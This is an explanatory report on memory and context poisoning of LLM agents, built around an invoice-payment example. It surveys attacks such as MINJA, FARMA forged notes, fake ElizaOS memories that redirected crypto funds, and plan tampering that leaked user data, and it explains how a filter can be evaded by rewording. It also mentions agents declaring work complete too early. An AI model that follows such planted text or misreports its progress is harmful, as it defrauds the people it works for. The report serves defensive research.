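# Keeping an AI agent's workflow record outside its context window as a defence against memory and context poisoning

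## How an agent keeps track of its work

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is a system that uses the model's output to carry out a series of actions until it completes a task, such as booking a trip, repairing software or paying a bill. Most agents track their progress through text alone. The agent feeds the conversation so far, notes from earlier sessions and the results of earlier actions back into the model, which bases its next output on them. Anyone who can alter that text can make the agent skip a required check, repeat a payment or act out of order. One defence is to have ordinary program code keep a separate record of completed steps that neither the model nor its notes can change.

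Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, point out that LLMs are stateless, meaning that each call uses only the text that comes with it and the model keeps nothing from the call afterwards. This is why agents depend on text. The text a model can read when it produces its next output is its context window. The runtime, the ordinary program around the model, does everything else. It builds the context, carries out the model's tool calls and stores its data. A tool is any function the runtime can run on request, such as a database lookup or a bank transfer.

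### The agent loop

Suppose that a company has an agent handle invoice 4471, for $500, in four steps:

- S1: check the supplier's bank details against the company's register of suppliers.
- S2: get the finance manager's confirmation.
- S3: pay.
- S4: file the receipt.

The runtime first builds the context from the company's instructions, a description of the available tools, the text of the invoice and any saved notes that seem relevant, and sends it to the model. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text naming a tool and the values to run it with. For S1, these would be the register lookup and the supplier's name. The tool call is only a proposal, and nothing happens outside the model until the runtime runs the lookup. The runtime then adds the register's reply to the context as text and calls the model again. The new output might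 be a message to the finance manager, and the loop continues through S3 and S4.

*Isolated but Exposed* (2026) divides each pass through this loop into four stages: memory retrieval, planning, action and memory writing. The loop ends when the model gives a final response or the agent reaches the platform's limit on tool calls. Only the action stage affects the outside world, so a planning mistake has no outside effect until the runtime acts on it. *Cordon* (2026) describes the action stage as the point where model outputs become operations that read private data, run commands, edit files, call other services and send messages.

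The bookkeeping in this loop is very thin. In the notation of *AgentSys* (2026), cₖ is the context after step k, and τₖ is the newest turn, which holds the latest reasoning, action and observation. The context grows by the rule

cₖ = cₖ₋₁ ⊕ τₖ

where ⊕ means "append". No term in this rule stands for "S1 is done". For the model, the completion of S1 exists only as a stretch of text somewhere inside the context, in the same sequence as the text of the invoice, which somebody outside the company wrote. *AgentSys* identifies this indiscriminate accumulation as a source of vulnerability once outside material contains hostile content.

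### Where the progress information sits

For a short task, the conversation is a sufficient record. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code that the context window holds the entire conversation, including every message, every file the agent reads and every command's output. It also warns that the window fills fast and that performance degrades as it fills. Runtimes therefore remove parts of the conversation. Some keep a sliding window, which drops the oldest passes. Others use context editing, which Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes as selective removal of stale material such as old tool results. This is sensible, but for invoice 4471 it could remove the only direct evidence in the context that S1 took place, because the register's reply is an old tool result by the time the agent reaches S3.

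A summary often replaces the text that the runtime removed. A model writes the summary and may make errors that matter. For example, a lookup that timed out can become "looked up the supplier's bank details" and, one summary later, "bank details checked". AAIF's *Agent memory* warns that summaries can drift from the evidence in this way, and recommends recording the source of each claim. A summary also carries forward any attacker's text in the conversation, according to Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem* (2025).

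Many tasks also outlast a single session. If the finance manager answers the next day, the runtime may have to start a new conversation, with a context window that contains nothing from the old one. The runtime can carry information over in persistent memory, which consists of notes, summaries or past records that it saves between sessions and reads back into the context window. Agents differ in whether the model chooses what to save. Spring (2026), which publishes a framework for building such software in Java, offers two memory components and recommends using them together. One automatically keeps every turn of the current conversation, within a sliding window. The other lets the model choose what to write into text files that last indefinitely.

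Retrieval can also miss entries the agent needs. The long-term store in *Isolated but Exposed* is a vector database, which returns the entries whose content is most similar to a query. If the entry recording the payment of invoice 4471 ranks too low to be returned, the context will contain no trace of the payment, and the model cannot distinguish a missing entry from a payment that was never made.

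For long jobs, developers often add a progress file. In its guidance on long-running scientific work, Anthropic suggests using a file named CHANGELOG.md as the agent's portable long-term memory. It lists the current status, completed tasks, failed approaches and why they failed, accuracy at key checkpoints, and known limitations. In the standing instructions, the developer tells the agent to update the file continuously. Anthropic regards the failed approaches as the most important entries because later sessions would otherwise repeat them.

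A progress file already sits outside the context window, so location alone does not make a record trustworthy. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of this design space, describes external memory as providing continuity, because partly completed work no longer depends on a short-lived prompt and an interrupted job can resume from a checkpoint. This solves the problem of forgetting but does not make the saved text true. In most of these designs, the model writes the note marking a step complete, and a later call to the model reads the note and treats it as fact. Rahman and Kim observe that the agent has no way to check whether an entry is genuine.

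### Two false beliefs about progress

The workflow state is the set of facts that determine what may happen next in a task: the steps done, the approvals given, and the actions already carried out. A belief, used here without implying consciousness, is what the agent treats as true in its output, given its context. In a healthy run, the agent's beliefs match the workflow state. When they differ, the damage depends on which step the agent is wrong about and whether it treats that step as done or not done.

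If the agent believes S1 is done when nobody has run the lookup, it asks for confirmation and then pays $500 into whatever account the invoice gives. The lookup would have exposed an account number replaced by a fraudster. Similarly, if the agent falsely believes that the finance manager has confirmed, it skips the human check at S2.

The opposite error matters at S3. If the payment has gone out but nothing in the context shows it, the agent pays again, and the company sends $1,000 for a $500 invoice. The agent has followed its procedure faithfully but is wrong about which step it has reached.

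The opposite errors do much less harm. An agent that wrongly treats S1 as undone looks up the supplier a second time, which takes a little longer and costs a little money. An agent that wrongly treats S3 as done leaves a supplier unpaid, and the supplier will usually complain. The greater danger is generally in skipping a check or repeating a payment. A defence therefore has to stop the agent from accepting an unverified claim that a check has happened, and from assuming that a payment hasn't happened because there is no sign of it.

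Both errors appear in the threat catalogue of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes memory poisoning as a way for attackers to corrupt stored information and bypass security checks, and adds that attacks on short-term memory can make agents repeat sensitive operations. In one scenario, an attacker repeatedly reinforces a false pricing rule in a travel-booking agent's memory until the system treats chartered flights as free and stops validating payments.

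Both errors can also occur without an attacker. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, a summary of engineering work that Anthropic published in November 2025, reports that coding agents that lost their memory between sessions duplicated work or declared projects complete too early. These are the same two errors, but here they waste effort instead of money. An attacker who tries to cause them is exploiting a weakness that agents show in ordinary use.

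### Prompt injection, memory poisoning and context poisoning

Writers on agent security use several overlapping terms for the ways text can mislead an agent. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that makes it do what an attacker wants, such as a line hidden in the invoice that directs the agent to a different bank account. It remains the best-known weakness of these systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP's August 2026 list of risks for LLM applications ranks it first for the third year running, although recorded incidents are relatively few.

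Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in an agent's persistent memory so that it affects later work. The content need not include an instruction. It could be a forged note that the bank details for invoice 4471 have passed their check. Context poisoning, the broadest of the terms, covers the corruption of anything that enters the context window, such as a falsified reply from the supplier register, even if the agent never saves it.

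One incident can fall under all of these headings. Microsoft (2026) lists hidden instructions in documents, emails and web pages among the ways to manipulate an assistant's memory. In such a case, prompt injection poisons the memory, which then poisons the context when the runtime reads it back in. Documents also use the terms differently. OWASP's catalogue applies "memory poisoning" to short-term as well as long-term memory, so the term covers much of what this report calls context poisoning.

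Memory and Context Poisoning is the sixth entry (ASI06) in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), the list had more than 100 contributors, and a review board with members from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated it. Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads the project, gives OWASP's one-sentence definition in the slides for *Agentic Security*. Under this definition, adversaries "poison RAG stores, memory, or context windows" to plant falsehoods, skew the agent's logic or set off hidden or risky behaviour, in later sessions or in other agents as well. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the runtime fetches passages from a document store and places them in the context. The slide is marked as a release candidate and has the older title "Memory & Context Injection", but the same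 sentence appears under the final title in Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*.

ASI06's definition covers context windows as well as memory, so a single corrupted tool result, as in the invoice problem, seems to fall within it. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, however, a co-lead of the entry emphasizes persistence, meaning that the corrupted text stays available and keeps shaping later planning and tool use. Persistence makes matters worse for a payment but is not essential, because one false reply, read once, is enough to make the agent skip S1.

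Sotiropoulos also gives an example very similar to invoice 4471, though under a different entry, ASI09, which covers people's excessive trust in agents. An assistant reports that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. A poisoned memory entry influenced that verification, and the finance operator approves a fraudulent payment. In the invoice example, this corresponds to a false belief about S1 making S2 unreliable too, since the manager's confirmation is real but based on what the agent told her.

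### Letting the runtime keep the record

OWASP's recommended mitigations for memory poisoning mostly try to keep the memory clean by validating its content, isolating sessions, authenticating access, detecting anomalies, and taking snapshots so that operators can roll back. These measures are useful, but the agent's notes still determine what happens next. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends an audit trail of agent actions in tamper-evident storage that the agent cannot modify, which is closer to a remedy. On its own, an audit trail mainly helps people notice and reconstruct a bad payment. To prevent one, the runtime has to check the record before it acts.

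The central proposal is to divide the work between the model and the runtime. The model may propose any action based on its context, but only the runtime can write to the ledger, an append-only record of executed actions. Before the runtime carries out a proposed action, a piece of its code called a gate checks the ledger to determine whether the action may go ahead. If the agent proposes S3 for invoice 4471 and the ledger has no entry for S1, the gate blocks the payment, no matter how many notes in the agent's memory describe the bank details as checked.

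Rahman and Kim base their defence on this division in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They assume an attacker who can write to the agent's memory as often as he likes but cannot change its code, and so cannot control what the ledger contains. When an agent proposes to skip a safety step, their gate permits the skip only if the ledger shows that the step ran, and otherwise runs the step. This handles the false belief that S1 is done. The false belief that S3 is not done needs the same lookup with the opposite rule, which blocks the call if the ledger already has an entry for the payment.

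## How false information enters an agent's context and memory

Attackers can get false text into the model's context by at least six routes, most of which need no more access than a supplier or an ordinary user already has. Without such routes, a gate that checks a ledger would not be worth building. It is much less clear how often the false text changes a later action, partly because the published figures measure different things.

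When false text only has to work once, it enters the context and the next output reflects it. When it has to work later, it must clear three hurdles: the agent or its runtime must save it, a later session must read it back, and the model must then act on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write this as a product:

success = I_inj × I_ret × I_use

Each factor equals 1 if that stage (injection, retrieval or use) succeeds and 0 if it fails, so a single zero stops the attack.

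Researchers measure "attack success rate" at different points in this chain. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful once the malicious note is in storage. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the harmful reasoning at the end of the chain. The same attack could therefore have a rate of 90% under one definition and 5% under the other.

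Dash and colleagues also describe four ways an agent writes to its own memory. It may follow an explicit instruction to remember something. It may follow a standing policy in its system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions), often as vague as saving whatever seems important. It may condense a long conversation into a summary, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. An explicit instruction lets the attacker dictate the wording. In the other three cases the model decides what to keep, and typically nothing checks its choice before the entry is stored.

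### Invoices, web pages and other documents

An attacker can plant false information in a document that the agent will read. If the agent processes invoices, the attacker only has to send one. If hidden text in the invoice diverts only that payment, the attack is ordinary prompt injection and ends with the session. The attack lasts longer if the text gets the agent to save a false note that the supplier has changed banks. The agent retrieves this note when it processes the supplier's next invoice. That invoice may be genuine, so inspecting it won't reveal the attack.

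Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, to measure how often such notes are saved and used. In each of its 3,240 test cases, a file, web page, email or other outside material contains an attack while the agent does a routine task. After the session, a second language model checks the agent's stored memory for the planted instruction. The agent then gets a related request in a new session, and the second model judges whether the agent's response follows the instruction. Dash and colleagues ran two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on GPT-OSS-120B with default settings. The "used later" columns below count only the cases in which the agent had saved the instruction.

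| Kind of attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used later | HERMES: saved | HERMES: used later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Instruction that waits for the user to agree | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repetition aimed at the automatic summary | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact with no instruction | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
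| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Extra step in a learned procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying each pair of rates and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. Both agents used the same model, so the gap comes from their design. HERMES saves information more readily, and it puts a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. A false note about a supplier's bank would therefore be in the model's context even if the model never searched for it. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

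The attack that takes effect when the user gives a common affirmative reply is a problem for a payment workflow, because S2 exists to obtain such a reply.

These rates come from a single model. For email, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark gave the agent the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted data, instead of having the agent fetch it through a tool. Real deployments may not label such text.

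Pulipaka and colleagues set the attacker a harder task on six more recent models: writing one reusable template that worked in documents it had not been developed on and with many different false memories. They call the attack sleeper memory poisoning, because the false memory does nothing until a relevant request arrives. Their injection tests used 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. Of these memories, 500 were meant to influence the assistant's conversation and 200 an agent's actions. When the assistant managed its own memory through a tool, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the conversational memories and 91.5% of the action memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively.

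The tests of the later stages started new sessions with false memories placed among harmless ones. In the agent tests, a separate model that selected relevant memories retrieved the false one 94 to 98% of the time when the new request was on a related subject, and 13 to 18% when it was not. Once a related false memory was in the context, the models acted on it in 60 to 89% of cases.

The paper's abstract highlights that last range, which could be mistaken for the overall success rate. With all three stages combined, success rates in the agent tests ranged from 3% to 66% for related requests and from 0% to 5% for unrelated ones. Sonnet's low storage rate probably explains the 3% figure, since its rates for the three stages multiply to less than 4%. The invoice agent's work favours an attacker, however, because a false memory about paying suppliers is related to nearly everything that agent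 does.

The runtime made a large difference here too. GPT-5.5 stored almost everything in a setup modelled on OpenAI's own, and less in setups modelled on Claude and Gemini, which present documents and memory tools differently. Stricter system prompts brought storage close to zero for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but were less dependable on other models. On Kimi K2.6, one such prompt cut storage of conversational memories to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% once the researchers let the attack adapt to the prompt.

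Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude. On each product, 24 of the 25 attacks planted the intended memory. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the main tests, so the result confirms that deployed products are vulnerable but doesn't measure how often a new attack would work.

Memory poisoning can also have a commercial motive. In a February 2026 report on manipulating AI memory for profit, Microsoft calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Pulipaka and colleagues cite the report as evidence that planted recommendations can persist in real assistants. In their own example, a marketing page leaves an assistant with the false memory that its user prefers a certain brand of drink. A company's purchasing agent could acquire a preference for a supplier in the same way.

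### Replies from tools and services

An attacker can also control something that a tool returns, either by compromising the service or, in some cases, just by writing in a field that the service passes on. Suppose suppliers can edit the remarks in their own register entries. The agent receives those remarks during S1, in the same reply that it uses to check the bank details. They can mislead the agent immediately, and they can enter memory with the rest of the session.

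In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked hostile text through five memory systems. They combined tasks from office work, travel, banking and Slack into 155 sequences, running each task in a separate session with a fresh context. In the basic setup, they appended the text to one tool result in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary work. At the start of each later session, the runtime retrieved memories for the new task, and at the end it saved a record of the session.

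The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 sequences that stayed within one kind of work. The last column shows the results of repeating the test after another model had refined the hostile text against each memory system in a separate practice environment.

| Memory system | Stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected | Sequences affected, refined text |
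|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 66.7% |

Attacks rarely failed because the memory system had not stored the hostile text. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the text word for word, but its search returns short facts about how things are related, and those facts did not include the text. A-MEM searches notes of whole sessions, so it retrieved the text far more often. Even when retrieved, the unrefined text changed the agent's behaviour only about a quarter of the time on four of the systems, and less often on Mem0.

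A planted entry can also lead to additional entries. If the agent retrieves it and follows its instruction, the runtime saves a record of that session, so memory then holds both the original text and an account of the agent acting on it. Yang and colleagues found such additional entries in all five systems, and more of them after refinement. They suggest that several agreeing entries make the instruction look like an established requirement. If the invoice agent paid the wrong account once, the record of that payment would become a precedent for paying it again.

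A well-filled memory weakens the attack. Yang and colleagues loaded about fifty sessions of harmless conversation before sequences that mixed all four kinds of work. The share of later tasks affected fell for every system, to between 0% and 5.3%, compared with the same sequences without that history. It fell to 0% on Letta, which had previously had the highest share. On Memora, however, the 5.3% of tasks affected were spread across 45.2% of the sequences. A company whose agent pays invoices all day could therefore still be affected despite the low rate per task.

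### Automatic summaries and learned procedures

Automatic summarizing gives an attacker another opening without requiring more access, because a summary can carry hostile text forward. Dash and colleagues describe two ways an attacker can make this more likely. One is to repeat a claim across several inputs, in the same words or in paraphrase, because the summarizing model treats repetition as a sign of importance. The other is to adjust the length of the material so that the conversation reaches the threshold for a summary while it still contains the claim. HERMES has a threshold of only 2,200 characters, which helps explain why it saved the planted claim in 85.2% of these tests.

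The agent handling invoice 4471 is at risk while it waits overnight for the finance manager. Suppose the day's context holds the register's reply and several emails that mention a new bank account. The runtime summarizes this context, and the agent resumes from the summary the next morning. The summary may list the new account as fact, without indicating that it came from an email rather than the register. Summarization prompts usually don't require the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones.

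In some systems, a separate memory manager such as Mem0 watches the conversation and then writes to memory. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that a defence cannot intervene on the fly in these systems, because the agent has already taken in the hostile text by the time the manager runs. Condensing a session can also hinder the attacker. Mem0 extracts facts from a session instead of keeping it whole, and Yang and colleagues think this may be why it lost the hostile text in roughly 40% of their runs with unrefined text. Developers can't rely on this, because refining the text raised the rate at which Mem0 stored it from 60.8% to 77.4%.

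Corrupting a procedure is more serious than corrupting a fact, because the agent follows procedures step by step. HERMES can save a finished task as a "skill", and Dash and colleagues found no inspection of the content before it writes the file. If an attacker slips an extra step into one payment task, such as copying the invoice to an outside address, the agent may repeat that step every time it pays a supplier. HERMES also revises its skills with use and treats a step that ran without an error as validated, so later revisions may depend on the attacker's addition.

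### Questions that plant records

The routes so far bring in outside material, but an agent can also be made to write false records itself. Many agents store past questions with the reasoning that answered them, then retrieve the most similar ones as worked examples. Dong and colleagues showed that if such an agent keeps one memory for all its users, an ordinary user can make it store bad examples just by asking questions. The attack is called MINJA.

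In the invoice setting, the attacker would be someone with chat access to the agent. He asks a routine question about supplier A and adds that A's records are now kept under supplier B. The agent believes him and looks up B, and the runtime stores the question with that reasoning. He then asks similar questions, shortening the remark each time. The agent keeps reasoning the same way because it retrieves its own earlier answers. Memory then holds innocent-looking questions about A paired with reasoning that leads to B. When the agent later performs S1 for A, it may retrieve one of these and compare the invoice with B's bank details. If the attacker owns B and has put B's account on a forged invoice, the check passes.

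Dong and colleagues tested the attack on a medical-records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each pair of a victim and a substitute (such as two patients or two products), they mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 ordinary ones. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions produced the intended bad reasoning, their measure of injection success. Of the later questions about the victim, 76.8% led to the attacker's reasoning. Averages ranged from 57.0% on one set of patient records to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o.

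Sunil, Sinha and colleagues retested the MINJA attack on a medical-records agent in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) and found that its success depended heavily on what was already in memory. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.9% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory started with six legitimate records, two of them about the victim patient, success fell to 6.7% and 0% respectively.

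This result does not clearly refute the original, because the two experiments differ in several ways. Sunil and colleagues used one pair of patients, one target question and two attack questions in each trial, against up to fifteen in the original. They also measured similarity between questions by counting the character edits needed to turn one into the other, whereas Dong and colleagues mainly compared numerical representations of meaning. In the original, the memory already held ordinary questions, added alongside the attack, when the victim's questions came, but none of them mentioned the victim. The drop is most likely because correct records about the same patient compete with the false ones for retrieval.

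Dong and colleagues' figures partly support this. When they raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one set of patient records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. On a second set it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and on shopping it barely changed. A large memory therefore does not protect an agent by itself.

The claim of over 95% injection success is believable for agents that save everything they do, but injection success is a poor guide to eventual harm. In the re-test, Llama accepted 99.95% of the poisoned entries into memory, yet no attacks succeeded under those settings. With four attack questions and ten retrieved records instead of three, attack success rose to 27.3% on Llama and 38% on GPT-4o-mini. A developer who increases the number of retrieved records to make the agent better informed may therefore make an attack work that had seemed to fail.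 For the invoice agent, an established supplier with many correct past lookups would be fairly safe, while a new supplier with none would be exposed.

### Other agents

MINJA uses one user's questions to harm another user. The same kind of harm can pass between agents, or between two channels of one agent, when they share a memory. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Bots built with ElizaOS together managed more than $25 million in assets.

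The researchers first tried plain prompt injection on a bot built with ElizaOS. A reply on X asked the bot for money, and it sent 0.001 ether of real funds to the requester's account. Marking outside text as data, with an instruction not to obey anything inside the markers, stopped that attack. The researchers then targeted the bot's memory. ElizaOS kept its whole conversation history, from every user and platform, in one database. On Discord, the attacker posted a message that contained invented conversation in the format of that history and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The bot answered the question, and ElizaOS stored the entire message. When a user later asked the bot on X to transfer ether, it retrieved the invented history and sent the funds, this time on a test network, to the attacker's address.

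A company could reproduce these conditions without noticing. If the invoice agent shares its memory with a customer-service agent that anyone can write to, a stranger can plant text in that memory through customer service alone. The invoice agent then reads the planted text at S3 as part of the company's own records, although nobody has changed the invoice or the supplier register.

False information can also travel in direct messages between agents. Sunil and colleagues cite Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) for experiments in which malicious instructions spread from one model to another through the agents' normal interaction. The invoice agent faces this risk if it receives the result of S1 from a separate checking agent. An attacker who corrupts the checking agent can make a false result arrive from the expected source without any access to the invoice agent.

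### Direct changes to stored data

Finally, an attacker may be able to edit the memory database, log or state file directly. This requires write access, which the attacker might get through a misconfigured server, stolen credentials, a malicious browser extension or a job at the company. This attack is harder to set up, but it doesn't depend on getting a model to save the false information.

Patlan and colleagues inserted one instruction into the stored history of an ElizaOS agent that handles transfers on the Cosmos blockchain network. When a user requested a transfer to a named recipient, the agent sent test funds to the attacker instead. An attacker who did this to the invoice agent could redirect the $500 without changing invoice 4471 or the register.

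They also compared false memories with prompt injection on a benchmark of 135 multi-step cryptocurrency tasks and 564 attacks. Both kinds of attack used the same core hostile text. For prompt injection they added the most persuasive wrapping known from earlier work, and for memory only a neutral line introducing retrieved notes. False memories were still more effective, succeeding 55.1% of the time even on the strongest model tested, while the success rate of prompt injection fell to near zero on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The test placed the memories straight into the context, so the 55.1% doesn't account for the difficulty of planting them. Additional training cut the success rate of false memories from 85.1% to 1.7% on a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, in simple one-step tasks.

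In the experiment most relevant to a workflow, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025, *Context manipulation attacks*) studied attacks on the stored plans of open-source web-browsing agents. They used two agents, both running on GPT-4o. One, Agent-E, has a planner that divides a job into subtasks and a separate navigation agent that carries them out. After each subtask, the planner compares progress with the stored plan and gives the next instruction. The attackers could not alter the user's request, the web pages or the agent's code, and changed only the stored plan, once, at the beginning. When the planner accepted the altered plan, it passed the false steps to the navigation agent as its own instructions, so the experiment also tested false messages from one agent to another.

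The attacks in the main comparison were meant to make the agents send the user's name, birth date and address to an outside site during 45 realistic browsing tasks. Both agents had defences in their prompts that sharply reduced ordinary prompt injection. Altering the plan still succeeded in 46% of attempts on Agent-E. On Browser-use, which has no separate planner, false entries in the stored history succeeded in 63%. In both cases, the false steps followed naturally from the user's request. When the steps were on topic but lacked that logical link, success on Agent-E dropped to 20.6%.

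For invoice 4471, someone who can edit the plan might insert an instruction between S2 and S3 to update the supplier's account from the supplier's latest email. This would look like routine record-keeping, and the agent could carry it out after doing S1 and S2 properly. A cruder edit would falsely mark S1 as done.

In a separate test of Agent-E, Patlan and colleagues planted false answers to users' questions. The false answer prevailed in 94.7% of trials when the question was a matter of opinion, but in only 18.7% when it was a matter of fact, such as which country has the largest population. That resistance is unlikely to help with a payment, because a model's training may cover a country's population but not earlier checks on a supplier, for which the model has only the stored text.

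## False beliefs about finished steps, and why filters miss them

An agent relies on stored text even to know what it has done, so an attacker can mislead it with forged notes about its past work. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this weakness, called FARMA (Forged Amplifying Rationale Memory Attack). The forged notes contain no instructions. They state that a required safety step is already complete, so the agent skips it as redundant.

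### Forged notes in the agent's reasoning history

Many agents store records of their own decisions separately from facts and documents, in what Karamchandani and colleagues call the reasoning store. Agents consult it to avoid repeating work, which is usually sensible. In a test on 100 ordinary tasks, a medical-records agent retrieved entries from it 98% of the time and used them 63.3% of the time.

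FARMA requires write access to this store, for example through a compromised plugin. The attacker can't watch the agent run or change its system prompt, but he knows from public documentation how the agent formats its records. He copies that format, including the labels that name the agent as the author and mark the entry as verified.

The attacker starts with three forged notes, then adds more (ten in the main tests), each citing the earlier ones as precedent. The additions make the agent more likely to retrieve at least one forgery, and they make the false practice look well established. They also get past defences that search for entries that disagree with the rest, because the forgeries become the majority. When the agent reached invoice 4471, it would find a consistent history in which another system always verifies this supplier's bank details before an invoice arrives, and it would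 skip S1.

The researchers ran each task twice, once with an empty memory and once with the forged notes. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted safely in the first run and did what the attacker wanted in the second. Each setting had 50 trials. The medical-records agent imported unvalidated data in every trial, whether it ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the other two agents only on GPT-4o-mini, where the attack succeeded 52% of the time against a question-answering agent and 48% against a shopping agent.

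The researchers attribute this gap to the other evidence available to the model. The question-answering agent had two retrieved passages in its context, and the shopping agent had three product listings. The medical-records agent had no competing evidence and faced a simple choice between validating the data and importing it directly. They suggest that approvals of financial transactions may be equally exposed. S1 is such a case, since nothing in invoice 4471 shows whether anyone has run the lookup. However, the 100% figure comes from simulated agents that already had the forged notes in memory, so it does not account for the difficulty of planting them.

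### SENTINEL, a filter that scores the wording

Karamchandani and colleagues also propose a defence, SENTINEL, which screens memory entries in five layers. The first four look for suspicious keywords and distrust entries from unknown sources. FARMA's notes pass all four because they avoid the listed words and name the agent as their source. The fifth layer, the Reasoning Guard, stops FARMA. The attack succeeded in every trial on the medical-records agent when the researchers removed this layer, and never succeeded when they used it alone.

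The Reasoning Guard gives each note a score based on five signals:

F = 0.2 × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅)

- s₁ rises if the note reads like the agent's own reasoning but declares an outside or unknown source.
- s₂ rises if the note cites more earlier runs than the store contains.
- s₃ rises with the number of phrases typical of forged logs.
- s₄ rises if the note claims a perfect record over a large number of runs.
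- s₅ rises if the note has the format of a forged log, such as a stock opening phrase.

Each signal is at most 1, and the guard rejects a note when F exceeds 0.5, so a rejection requires at least three signals. The basic forgery that the researchers trace through the system triggers exactly three: s₃, s₄ and s₅. If an attacker rewords it so that one of these drops to zero, F cannot exceed 0.4 and the note gets through. The later notes, which cite several earlier runs, also trigger s₂, so the attacker would have to remove two signals from those.

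SENTINEL cut the success rate of the original forgeries to 0% for the medical-records and shopping agents and to 6% for the question-answering agent. It rejected none of 326 harmless notes. These results are less impressive than they look, because the researchers tested the filter on notes made from the same FARMA templates they had analysed to compile its list of suspicious phrases. In a preliminary test, the Reasoning Guard gave no significant protection against a reworded attack by someone who knew the filter's patterns.

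### Stored preferences that change the order of steps

An attacker can also do harm by changing the order of the steps. If the agent pays invoice 4471 before checking the bank details, its history will contain all four steps, but the check will come too late to protect the $500.

*From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers such cases as part of what it calls memory control-flow attacks. The attacker, who has no direct access to the memory store, uses ordinary conversation to get the agent to save a standing preference about how to use its tools. The agent then retrieves this preference during later, harmless tasks. The researchers built tasks around 36 real tools from each of two developer frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and counted a reordering attack as successful only if the agent broke a required sequence. This happened in 52.8% to 69.4% of trials, depending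 on the framework and the model (GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash). It never happened when the memory was empty or held only a harmless preference.

The paper's main finding, that over 90% of trials were vulnerable, mostly reflects a different attack, in which the stored preference makes the agent choose a risky tool over a safe one. Most of the follow-up tests also covered only tool choice. In those tests, the agent returned to the risky tool every time after a written correction. Summarizing the conversation before saving it removed over a third of the malicious preferences, but all the rest still worked.

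The system prompt favoured the attacker by telling the agent to put stored preferences above its default guidelines. Without that instruction, the tool-choice attack still succeeded at least 94.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues did not repeat this check for attacks on step order.

As another defence, they tested splitting the memory into two stores, one for the developer's rules and one for the user's preferences, and telling the model that the rules take priority. On LangChain, this reduced the success rate of the tool-choice attack from 100% to 8.3% for GPT-5 mini, but only to 63.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On LlamaIndex, Gemini's rate stayed at 100%. When the defence failed, it was usually because the model had both the rule and the preference in its context and followed the preference. Separate stores offer limited protection as long as the model decides which one to follow.

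Work that spans several sessions carries an additional risk. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, found that agents on three models carried out a harmful action in 61% to 95% of cases when an earlier session had produced the result that seemed to justify it, and in 52% to 68% when everything happened in one session. They call this the "fait accompli" effect, and suggest that the model in the later session takes the earlier result as given and only decides what to do next. Work on invoice 4471 spans more than one session whenever the finance manager replies the next day.

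### Agents that overstate their own work

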